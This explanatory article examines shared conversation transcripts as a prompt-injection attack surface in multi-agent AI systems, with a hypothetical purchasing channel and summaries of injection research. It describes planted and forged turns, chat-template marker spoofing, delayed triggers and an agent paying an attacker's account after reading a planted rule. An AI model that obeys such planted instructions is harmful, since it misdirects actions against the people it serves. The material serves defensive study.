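# Shared conversation history as an attack surface in multi-agent AI systems

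## How several agents come to read one conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that some of what it writes triggers a search, an email or a payment. Developers often put several agents on one job, such as one to plan and another to carry out the plan. The agents coordinate by exchanging messages in a common conversation, where people may also write. The shared transcript is the record of messages that every agent in the conversation receives before it acts. Each message is called a turn and has an author and a role, which is a label for the kind of message it is.

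Agents act on what they read, so anyone who can add a turn has some influence over every agent in the conversation. The transcript is therefore part of the system's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can try to make the system misbehave. A planted turn is a message that an attacker gets into the transcript to steer a later action, and it need not look like an attack. How a message in a chat window leads to, for example, a payment depends on the software around the language model.

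### Models without memory

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Its internal numbers are set during training, and a conversation doesn't change them. When a chatbot appears to recall something from ten minutes ago, the software has sent it those words again. Developers call such an interface stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tells them to send the full history every time, and OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The model therefore receives the opening message of a conversation again for every later reply.

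Anthropic and OpenAI will both now keep the history on their own servers. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which let a developer send only the new messages and which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's stored conversations last much longer. Each has a permanent identifier, so a developer can pick it up again in another session, on another device or for another job. The model still has to process the old messages wherever they are stored, and when a developer chains one response to the next, OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input. If an attacker plants a turn in a stored conversation, it could well become part of the input to a job that nobody had thought of when the attacker wrote it.

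The model also has no record of its own with which to check the history it receives. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude and that they can supply synthetic ones. Developers have good reasons to do this, such as showing the model examples of the answers they want. But it also allows forged turns, which are planted turns falsely attributed to the assistant, the system or another user.

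### One stream of text

Software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, lists the common roles: "system" for directions on how the model should behave, "user" for the user's messages and "assistant" for the model's replies. Agents add a fourth role, "tool", for results from a search or a database. The directions usually come first and make up the system context, the instructions that a model treats as governing the whole conversation.

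A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, turns this list into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model receives it. Suppose the system message describes a purchasing assistant and the user asks the price of paper. One common kind of template writes a marker that opens a system message, then the description, then an end marker. It does the same for the user's question. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

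The roles are markers in a text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that only these markers distinguish system instructions from user requests and tool outputs. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart. Training teaches a model to treat text differently depending on the marker in front of it, but this learned behavior can fail.

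Roles also don't identify individual people. A manager, a colleague and a visitor in the same conversation are usually all labeled "user". In a sample message from Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026), each past message in the history has a role and its content, but no field for which person wrote it. A framework can also keep names, but if the template has markers only for roles, the model receives a name as ordinary text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists keeping track of who is speaking among the core difficulties of serving several people with one agent, and warns that mistakes increase with more users and longer histories.

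The software assigns each message's role. AG2's *GroupChat*, the manual for one multi-agent framework, gives an example. When AG2 asks a model which agent should speak next, it labels the question "system" by default, but Mistral's interface requires the last message to come from a "user", so developers can change the label. On several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, a developer can insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the instructions at the top. On these models, a bug that lets an outsider choose a message's role could therefore give that outsider the highest authority in the conversation at any point, not just at the start.

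### Group chats for agents

Everything described so far requires only one agent. Several agents came to share a conversation through frameworks that treat them like participants in a group chat. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source framework of the same name in which agents solve tasks by exchanging messages. In its group chat, a manager repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to the other participants. The participating agents "share the same context", and a human can also take part.

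AutoGen now gets only fixes, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, but other frameworks still use its design. In Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) calls AutoGen's successor, all agents in a group chat see the full conversation history. Each agent has a separate session, but Microsoft explains that the orchestrator brings every session up to date before the agent's turn, so the separation doesn't limit what an agent reads. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, also broadcasts every message to all agents. Swarms' *GroupChat insight* describes a simpler arrangement in which agents have no individual inboxes and all read one conversation object when they bid to speak. A new message is visible to all of them on the following turn.

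In other systems, agents share history by default, which can surprise the developer. A developer using Google's Agent Development Kit described one such case in a post on Google's developer forum, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*. The developer had passed one chosen piece of data from one agent to the next, but found that the kit also added the first agent's entire output to the second agent's history. The setting that looked like a fix removed only the user's opening message.

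A transcript can be shared even with only one agent. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes a conversation that friends or colleagues share with one assistant. That is enough for cross-user poisoning, in which one user's ordinary-looking message changes what a shared agent does for other users.

Designers choose whether every agent gets the whole conversation. Microsoft engineers compared three ways of passing context: a shared store, a separate store for each agent, and a coordinator that puts selected history into each message. They chose the coordinator, partly so that it could decide what each agent sees, and had it summarize the history after every ten turns. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a team of security agents that pass on no message history between runs. They work from a journal, a scored review of findings and a timeline, because Slack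 found that too much sharing encourages confirmation bias. These designs come close to history segmentation, which gives each agent or task only the part of the transcript it needs. Slack's agents still have one text in common, because they all receive the journal.

### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as an instruction. Hofer and colleagues distinguish two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's input to override the system instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in outside material, such as an email or a web page, that the agent fetches while working. The researchers tested the indirect form on 80 pairs of tasks, one honest and one malicious, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.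 Their best automated method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% against GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model.

The main answer from model developers is the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits it to Wallace and colleagues (2024) and gives the usual order of priority as system, then user, then tool output. On this view, an indirect injection is an instruction in a tool output that would override the user's, and a well-trained model should ignore it. OpenAI's published rules for its models contain a longer "chain of command", which *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes as running from the platform's rules through the application developer to the end user.

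*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the rule for levels numbered downwards from L₀, the highest. If instructions from two levels Lᵢ and Lⱼ (i < j) conflict, the model must follow Lᵢ; if they are compatible, it follows both. With five levels (platform, developer, per-user settings, user message, and data or tool output), the model has ten pairs to get right.

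The hierarchy has two gaps that matter for a shared transcript. None of the ten pairs has both members on the same level, so the rule cannot decide between one user and another. Under the hierarchy, the model should also follow a lower-ranked instruction when there is no conflict, but the ranking does not define the instruction's scope, meaning the people, tasks and period to which it properly applies. A developer cannot easily add a rank for guests, since training fixes the role labels. Trust labels, which record where a turn came from and how much authority it has, are one attempt to supply what the hierarchy lacks.

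### The purchasing channel

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a purchasing channel with three agents. The planning agent draws up lists of orders, the buying agent places and pays for them, and the reporting agent keeps the accounts. A few employees and a temporary guest contractor write in the channel. The conversation is 20 turns long.

| Turn | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
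| 1 | Office manager | Asks for the month's supplies |
| 2 | Planning agent | Proposes a list of orders |
| 3 | Guest contractor | Mentions a "house rule" about which account small orders are paid to |
| 4–5 | Planning agent, buying agent | Revised list; supplier quotes |
| 6 | Office manager | Approves the list |
| 7–8 | Buying agent, reporting agent | Large orders placed; running total |
| 9 | Warehouse employee | Asks for a later delivery |
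| 10–13 | All three agents | New dates, confirmations, weekly summary |
| 14 | Office manager | Asks for printer toner, a small order |
| 15 | Buying agent | Pays for the toner, to the wrong account |
| 16 | Reporting agent | Records the payment |
| 17 | Office manager | Asks for the monthly report |
| 18–19 | Reporting agent, planning agent | Report; plan for next month |
| 20 | Warehouse employee | Confirms the deliveries |

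The contractor controls the account that posts turn 3 and writes under their own name, so the turn is planted but not forged. People take it for housekeeping, and nobody objects in the 17 turns that follow, of which people write 5 and agents write 12.

At turn 4 the manager program picks the planning agent. That agent receives its system context, which is about drawing up lists, followed by turns 1 to 3. Its own earlier message has the role "assistant", while the office manager's request and the contractor's rule both have the role "user". The buying and reporting agents have received the same three turns by broadcast, each beneath its own system context, but neither writes anything yet. Nobody is paying for anything yet, so the rule does not apply. The planning agent may ignore the rule or may copy it into the notes on the revised list, where it would appear a second time, under the planning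 agent's name.

By turn 15, all three agents have turns 1 to 14 in their context, and agents wrote nine of those turns. The buying agent acts next. Its system context tells it to pay for approved orders according to the channel's instructions. Turn 14 specifies the toner and the price but not the account to pay, which the payment tool requires. The company's practice is to pay the supplier's account on file, but the transcript doesn't mention this because every employee already knows it. Turn 3 does specify an account for small orders, and the buying agent uses it.

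A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly could make the same payment, because the contractor and the office manager are both users and their instructions do not conflict. If the developer had written the correct account into the system context, there would have been a conflict, and the hierarchy would have resolved it correctly. The reporting agent does not catch the problem, because the payment matches the rule when it reads both at turn 16.

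The agents in the example have more power than those in some group chats. Microsoft's training page *Use group chat orchestration* notes that agents in this pattern typically contribute to the discussion and do not directly change running systems. If no agent in a group chat could pay, send or delete anything, the damage would be limited to bad advice.

An injection in the current request arrives with the action it is meant to influence. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the hostile text was in material that the agent fetched for its current task. In the purchasing channel, by contrast, the rule comes eleven turns before the payment. A filter that inspects each message as it arrives receives an office rule at turn 3, when no payment is pending, and an honest request for toner at turn 14. *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co,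 opens with a similar case, in which an instruction in an old support ticket enters at turn 3 and diverts money at turn 15. The post names no company and includes no logs, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish how common it is.

The software also sends the planted turn, turn 3, to a model for each of the 12 later agent turns, eight of them before the payment. It does so more often if a model also chooses the speakers. Most of these calls are harmless, because only the buying agent can pay and only a small order fits the rule. But the repetition meant that the contractor did not have to know when a small order would come or who would ask for it. If the office manager had asked for the toner at turn 17 instead, the rule would still have been in the buying agent's input.

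## Threat models: who can plant a turn and what counts as success

The guest contractor in the purchasing channel needed only an account to add text to the shared transcript. An outsider without an account has to find another route, and the route affects who the agents treat as the author. A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and which outcome counts as a success. Studies of shared transcripts differ on both points, so their success rates often can't be compared directly.

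### Four routes into the transcript

The simplest route is an ordinary message from a participant. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced cross-user poisoning, gives attackers only the access any user has. They write through the normal interface, send a limited number of messages and get a normal reply to each. They can't edit or delete anything, and they don't need to know the model's internals. Their message can read like a helpful policy, because a group assistant is meant to take instructions from several people. Patlan and colleagues add that the same thing can happen without an attacker, when an honest user's request persists and affects somebody else's task.

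An outsider can instead put text in a document or other source that an agent will fetch, which can take very little access. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) lists three attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. A single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories, and a message in a public Slack channel led Slack AI to leak content from private channels. For such an attack to work, the agent has to fetch the text, and the model has to follow it despite the text's low rank in the instruction hierarchy.

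There are two ways to forge a turn so that it carries someone else's authority. The easier way is to format text to look like a system message or another user's request, which *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, calls structural spoofing. Anyone who can already send a message or plant a document can try this, but it works only if the model treats the imitation as genuine. The harder way is to change the stored role or author of a message, which requires write access to the history. A carelessly designed website can give every visitor that access. If it keeps the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepts whatever history the browser sends back, any visitor can invent earlier replies by the assistant.

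A summary can preserve an instruction after the original message is dropped. Suppose the purchasing channel used the design by Microsoft's engineers in which a coordinator summarizes the history after every ten turns. At turn 15, the buying agent would read a summary of turns 1 to 10 instead of the turns themselves. If the summary included the account for small orders but not who had named it, the contractor's remark would look like an established fact about the company.

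The attacker still needs one of the other routes to get in and doesn't control what the summary keeps. The summary may just as easily drop the rule, which would protect the channel. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for a related problem, poisoned memory that agents carry between sessions. In 31 of its test sequences, the agent first works through an average of 48 harmless sessions, or about 500 messages, so the poisoned memory has to compete with many ordinary ones.

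| Route | Access the attacker needs | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | An account in the conversation | The attacker |
| Tool result or document | A way to put text where an agent will fetch it | An outside source |
| Forged turn, imitated format | Either of the above | The system, the assistant or another user |
| Forged turn, altered record | Write access to the stored history | The system, the assistant or another user |
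| Summary | Any of the above, plus wording that survives the summary | Whichever agent or program wrote the summary |

### A formal model of the transcript

Patlan and colleagues give a precise model of the ordinary-message route. They write the transcript after t turns as a list of messages, Hₜ = (m₁, …, mₜ), and each message as four items:

mᵢ = (rᵢ, uᵢ, xᵢ, Wᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the role (user or assistant), uᵢ is the speaker, xᵢ is the text and Wᵢ is the tool trace, a record of each tool call in that turn and what it returned. A user's message has an empty trace. On its turn, an agent reads all of Hₜ, makes a tool call, adds the call and its result to the trace, and repeats this until it sends a reply. The software then appends the reply and its trace to the transcript.

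Some users are attackers and the rest are benign. An attacker picks a sequence of actions, S, for the agent to carry out. The attack succeeds if, in a later turn, the agent is serving a benign user and its actions match S.

In the purchasing channel, the contractor's message is m₃. It has the role "user", the contractor as speaker, the house rule as text and no tool trace. S contains one action, a payment to the contractor's account. The attack succeeds at turn 15 because W₁₅ contains that payment and the buying agent is serving the office manager. If the planning agent had only copied the rule into its notes at turn 4, the attack would not yet have succeeded. A payment that the contractor had openly requested for themselves wouldn't count either. One matching action is enough, whatever the amount.

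*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) counts success differently, separating successful injections that show up in the agent's final reply from covert ones that leave no trace there. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to capture every small order for a year, though it may not matter to one who wants to steal only once.

The formal model covers only one of the four routes, because it has one agent and its attackers cannot tamper with the record. The other three could be represented with some adjustments. A hostile document would be part of a tool trace, a forged turn would be a message with a false r or u, and a summary would replace several messages with a single one whose speaker is the agent. To represent the purchasing channel, the model would also need three agents that read the same Hₜ under different system contexts.

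### What people see and what agents read

Patlan and colleagues also define a second, smaller transcript for users. In their tests, several groups of users work on separate tasks with the same agent. The agent reads every group's conversation and all tool traces, but each group sees only its own members' messages and the agent's replies to that group.

This gap helps explain why people miss a planted turn. In an example from the paper, one user tells the agent to include a link in all reminders, and another user later finds the link in a reminder. Someone who never saw the first user's message has no reason to connect the link to it.

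But the experiment assumes this gap. A language model played the users, and the test software showed it only the smaller transcript. Patlan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people in forums ignore messages that don't concern them, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. In the purchasing channel, anybody can scroll up to turn 3. The difference there is mostly in attention, because people read the rule once while the agents receive it at every call.

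No published study appears to have tested whether people can spot a planted turn in a shared transcript. The nearest experiments test whether people notice that an agent's behavior or output has gone wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did simulated work with compromised agents across nine scenarios from fields such as healthcare and software development. Only 8.6% perceived the attacks, and in some scenarios domain experts were more susceptible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without raising an error. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

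Both results suggest that people would be bad at spotting planted turns, but neither measures how often they spot them. A reader of turn 3 has even less evidence than these participants had, because nothing has gone wrong yet. But a channel has several readers, and only one of them needs to know the correct account to spot the planted turn.

Attack scanners have a similar difficulty. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed an authorization the user had never given. Prompt Guard 2, an injection classifier, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails contained none of the usual phrases about ignoring instructions, and the classifier examined only the email, which doesn't show what the user has authorized. The house rule at turn 3 is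 the same kind of text. To recognize it as false, a reader has to know how the company pays its suppliers.

Tests of detectors can also leave out the delay that makes a planted turn useful. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, a moment counts as an attack if the agent has just read a tool output containing injected text. Under that rule, the moment before the payment at turn 15 would count as clean. The same paper found that simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the moment's position in it, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. A detector can therefore score well there without recognizing injections.

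### How exposure adds up

The agents in the purchasing channel take 12 turns after the contractor's message. Count one model call for each, and suppose that every call had an independent 5% chance of obeying the rule. The chance that all 12 ignore it would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

So a message that stays in the transcript can be more useful to an attacker than one that an agent reads once. But the 46% figure depends on the calls being independent and equally risky, and they are neither.

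Of the 12 calls, only the one at turn 15 could make the payment the attacker wants. If the buying agent has a 5% chance of obeying at turn 15, the attack has a 5% chance of succeeding over the whole conversation.

Even if the attack could succeed on all 12 calls, their outcomes would share causes, because every call includes the same planted words and the same model may process them all. If 5% of planted messages were worded so well that they always worked and the rest never did, the average chance per call would still be 5%, but the chance of at least one success would also be 5%, because repetition would add nothing. If half of the messages worked 10% of the time and the other half never did, the chance of at least one success would be about 36%. In the unlikely case that no two calls in the same conversation could both succeed, the chances would add up to 60%. A measured rate of 5% per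 call is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 60% for the conversation.

Patlan and colleagues' results, from 2025 models, also count against independence. In the most vulnerable of their three environments, attacks succeeded at least once in about 86% of runs with five tasks in a conversation. If the tasks were independent, each would need a success rate of about 33% to produce that figure, and attacks would succeed on four or more tasks in only about 5% of the successful runs. In the experiments, they did so in a majority of the successful runs.

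Earlier calls can also change later ones. If the planning agent copies the rule into its notes, for example, the buying agent reads it twice. A formula that allows for this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₂)

where each p is the chance that a call obeys the rule given that no earlier call has. It holds without any assumption of independence, but it needs 12 separate estimates, most of which would be zero in this channel. For a real system, the number of calls that could carry out the attacker's action is a better guide to the risk than the number of calls that include the message.

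### A catalogue of predicted threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, try to list the threats that arise when agents work together. They wrote the catalogue, which has 193 main entries, in March 2026 in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. In entry RMP_4_9, on AutoGen's group chat, they predict that an early injection into the shared history will reach every agent for the rest of the conversation, so the attacker doesn't have to compromise them one by one. RMP_14_2 covers attacks through summaries. An attacker words an early instruction so that it survives compression while harmless context gets cut, and the next agent inherits the summary without seeing what was removed. In RMP_1_2, they predict that people will miss such attacks because history displays mix users' messages, tool outputs and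 agents' conclusions without labelling them.

These entries are predictions that an AI model drafted. Nguyen and colleagues compiled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a generative model to look for threats in each part and explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the team revised or removed the weak ones. A literature search for each threat was still under way at publication.

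The method is good at producing a long list of attacks to test, but it can't show how often any of them works. RMP_4_9 cites the same four works as three other entries about quite different software features, so those works are probably general background rather than tests of AutoGen's group chat. The entry's claim that poisoning affects all later agents "equally" is too strong, since agents differ in what they can do. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar prediction about shared spaces but adds that the same openness lets agents check one another.

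A later experiment supports part of the prediction. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that poisoning within a session succeeded in 92.8% of attempts on AutoGen and 66.9% on OpenClaw, the highest and lowest rates among the frameworks tested. OpenClaw also had the lowest accuracy without an attack, so its lower rate may not reflect better security. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's information influenced later responses. Many of these successes might not count under Patlan and colleagues' criterion, which requires a harmful action on behalf of someone else.

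### An attacker who only reads

A shared transcript can also help an attacker who never plants a turn in it. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, study an attacker who can read a harmless conversation between a user and an agent but cannot change it. Later, the attacker can place one message in an outside source such as an email, a web page or a tool result. In the purchasing channel, an attacker could learn from the transcript that the office manager is waiting for toner and then send an invoice that mentions the order.

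For each test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a five-message conversation based on public customer-service and task dialogues, without access to the attacker's goal. The researchers froze the conversation before the attack began. An automated attacker then extracted facts from the conversation, such as a failed transfer or a deadline, and recorded which turn each came from. It wrote a single message that presented one of these facts as a reason for the malicious action. Different versions of the message stressed importance, urgency or the consequences of not acting. The attacker got one attempt per case and no feedback.

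The main results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to do banking, travel and office tasks. Against Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, the attack success rate was 20.3% with the benchmark's standard attack and 33.8% with ContextLure. The paper's abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but in the main results table that number is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack. Attack success rates ranged from 11.2% on GLM-5.1 to 41.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

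The rise of 13.5 points overstates what the attacker gained from reading the history. ChatInject, an earlier attack that imitates the markers of a chat template, reached 32.3% on the same model without using the conversation. In a separate comparison by Han and colleagues, the standard attack succeeded in 24.6% of cases, persuasive rewriting without a fact from the conversation in 38.0%, and rewriting with such a fact in 44.6%. On those figures, rewriting contributed about 13 points and the fact less than 7, though the paper gives no margins of error. The conversations were short and synthetic, so a long real transcript could offer an attacker better material.

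This attacker gives up the delay that protects a planted turn, so a filter can inspect the hostile message during the task it is meant to change. In the tests, the best detector cut the full attack's success rate from 44.6% to 6.2%.

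## Experiments on why a model obeys an old message

The contractor's rule in the purchasing channel does no harm until turn 15, when the buying agent treats it as an instruction that still applies. Researchers have tested three possible reasons for this. The text may look or sound like it came from a trusted role, something in the current task may match a name or condition in the text, or its position in the context may give it extra weight. Almost all the experiments use one agent and one user, and in many of them the hostile text arrives during the task it is meant to change.

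### Imitating a trusted role

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested whether forged role markers give a text more authority. They hid a malicious instruction in a tool's output, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. The instruction either stood alone or was part of an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why the action is needed and the assistant agrees to carry it out. They tested each version in plain text and with the target model's own chat-template markers, which made parts of the tool output look like system, user and assistant turns. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked them by hand.

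They ran all four versions on six open models, among them Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5 and Llama-4-Maverick from 2025. The average attack success rates on two benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Instruction alone, plain text | Instruction alone, forged markers | Invented dialogue, plain text | Invented dialogue, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

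The forged markers made a larger and more consistent difference than the invented dialogue. In plain text, the dialogue halved the success rate on one benchmark and almost quadrupled it on the other. Llama-4 accounts for most of the fall and Qwen3 for about half of the rise. With forged markers, the dialogue added six or seven percentage points on average, but it cut Kimi-K2's rate on AgentDojo from 29.3% to 13.9%. Longer dialogue barely changed the success rate, though the agents completed fewer of their users' real tasks.

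Two controls suggest that the models were responding to the markers themselves and not just to official-looking formatting. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 obeyed 57.2% of instructions in its own markers and at most 0.3% of those in any other model's. Chang and colleagues also replaced the markers' characters with lookalikes that a person would hardly notice but the model receives as different tokens. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell to about the plain-text level in all three models they tested. A filter that deletes exact copies of the markers would not be enough, because markers with a tenth of their characters randomly changed still succeeded more often than plain text.

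A model can also mistake the role of text that contains no role markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on the same web text wrapped in the markers of five different roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they then put real users' words inside tool markers, the probes for four open models still gave those words an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

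These scores also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it, which sometimes stated that the user had written the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. That is a correlation, but another experiment changed the style directly. They gave six OpenAI models from 2025 forged reasoning that imitated each model's own. When they reworded it to remove the characteristic style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

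Attackers in a public contest had less success with forged history. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed a red-teaming competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, mostly from 2025. Participants could fill in one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, near the end of a prepared conversation.

| Strategy | Attempts | Attack success rate |
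|---|---|---|
| Fake delimiters | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Invented user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Instruction that waits for a condition | 10,072 | 3.2% |
| All attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |

Forged history did slightly better than average, but the competition results don't establish that the forgery was the reason. A language model gave each attempt about four strategy labels, so the rows share many of the same attempts. Instructions that wait for a condition are the closest to a planted turn, but the agent acted for only one turn after reading them, so the condition had little time to arise.

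The rates are also much lower than in ChatInject, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. The competition counted every draft a participant tried, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also did not reveal the attack in its final reply. Rates also varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks across all the models, those with invented messages worked about 30% of the time.

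The contractor in the purchasing channel, whose message already had the role "user", didn't need any of this.

### Names and triggers

An old text can also affect an agent through a name. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) studied planted content that keeps affecting an agent after the step that introduced it, and described this with three functions, two of which concern how the content becomes active.

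Name binding is a function N: S → H that maps each name in a set S to a handler in a set H, the code that runs when an agent uses that name. If an attacker registers new code under the name of a familiar tool, the agent's next call to that tool looks normal but runs the attacker's code. Event triggering is a function T: V → 2ˢ that maps each event in a set V to the names it activates. An error or a tool's reply can therefore set off the planted code without anyone asking for it. The remaining function, propagation, carries the effect into other sessions or to other agents.

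The house rule at turn 3 has a similar structure. It links the words "small orders" to an account, and the request for toner triggers that link. The comparison is loose because the buying agent makes the link by reading the transcript, and no software in the channel stores it.

Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in 20 models from ten families (nine according to the earlier conference abstract). The share of responses that reflected the planted content (the contamination rate) ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 70%. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 was at 50%. The rate differed greatly between tasks and was 98.9% in security analysis and 27.8% in code recommendation.

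To separate the causes, Wang tested every combination of the three mechanisms on two small models. Name binding alone produced 95% contamination in Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 45% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding event triggering raised each rate by only five percentage points, to 100% and 50%. Every combination without name binding gave 0%. That result is partly a consequence of the design, because the attack entered through the name binding and, as Wang acknowledges, removing the binding also removed the planted content.

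Some of the content also had more authority than a planted turn normally would. One of Wang's methods put false facts or preferences in the system prompt, and a model that follows a preference stated there is doing what developers trained it to do. The contamination rates therefore don't measure how often a model would obey the same words from a guest.

To measure how long different kinds of content last, Wang planted each kind in a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, added unrelated turns and tested the model again.

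| Planted content | Contamination at the start | Contamination after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Persona or sign-off | 90% | 10% |
| Fact that contradicts common knowledge | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so even the 100% results are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The conference abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* also reported 100% persistence for personas, but the revised paper no longer supports that figure. Smaller tests over 20 turns confirmed that preferences last, but two Qwen2.5-coder models kept accepting false facts that Llama had rejected.

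Wang's explanation is that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training but has nothing to check a preference against. This seems plausible, and it would apply to the house rule, which a model can't check against anything it learned from public text.

Another of Wang's tests suggests that the surrounding context helps planted content persist. When models checked their own answers in the same conversation, the effect on contamination ranged from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase. Contamination fell in all eight models tested, by a median of 36.5%, when a fresh call without the contaminated history did the checking instead.

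### Position and age

Experiments on position vary three things: where the hostile text is within a document, when the agent reads it, and how much happens between reading it and acting. Only the last corresponds to the delay between turn 3 and turn 15.

Studies disagree about where in a document an injection works best. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, moving the injection from the front to the end of a code-review task raised its success rate from 53% to 87%. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) also reports that the end of a source is often the most effective place. But in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which measured how often planted text got into an agent's memory, the very end worked poorly against Kimi-K2.6. On one measure, the rate was 3% there and 53% slightly earlier in the document. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 4% and 7%. Those tests had a defense switched on, which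 may have changed the pattern.

When an agent reads the injected text has no consistent effect either. In *ToolHazard* (2026), injections succeeded more often when agents read them earlier in a task. *Where You Inject Matters* tried all 24 reading orders in a set of workflow tasks, running 1,440 tests in total, and found little difference. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones.

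An early message may carry extra weight. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less as a system instruction the later it appears in the context, and that inserting real system markers did not reverse this. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that a harmful request succeeded more often when placed before a long harmless text than after it. But the request came openly from the user, so the study tests whether a model refuses, not whose instructions it follows.

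The experiment most similar to the delay in the purchasing channel used harmless rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, run in March and April 2026. The models read eight formatting rules from a file at turn 2 and then worked on a simulated server problem. Three of the rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report to which all the rules applied.

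Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number in every report, however late the request came. But it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation goes on, but keep following requirements.

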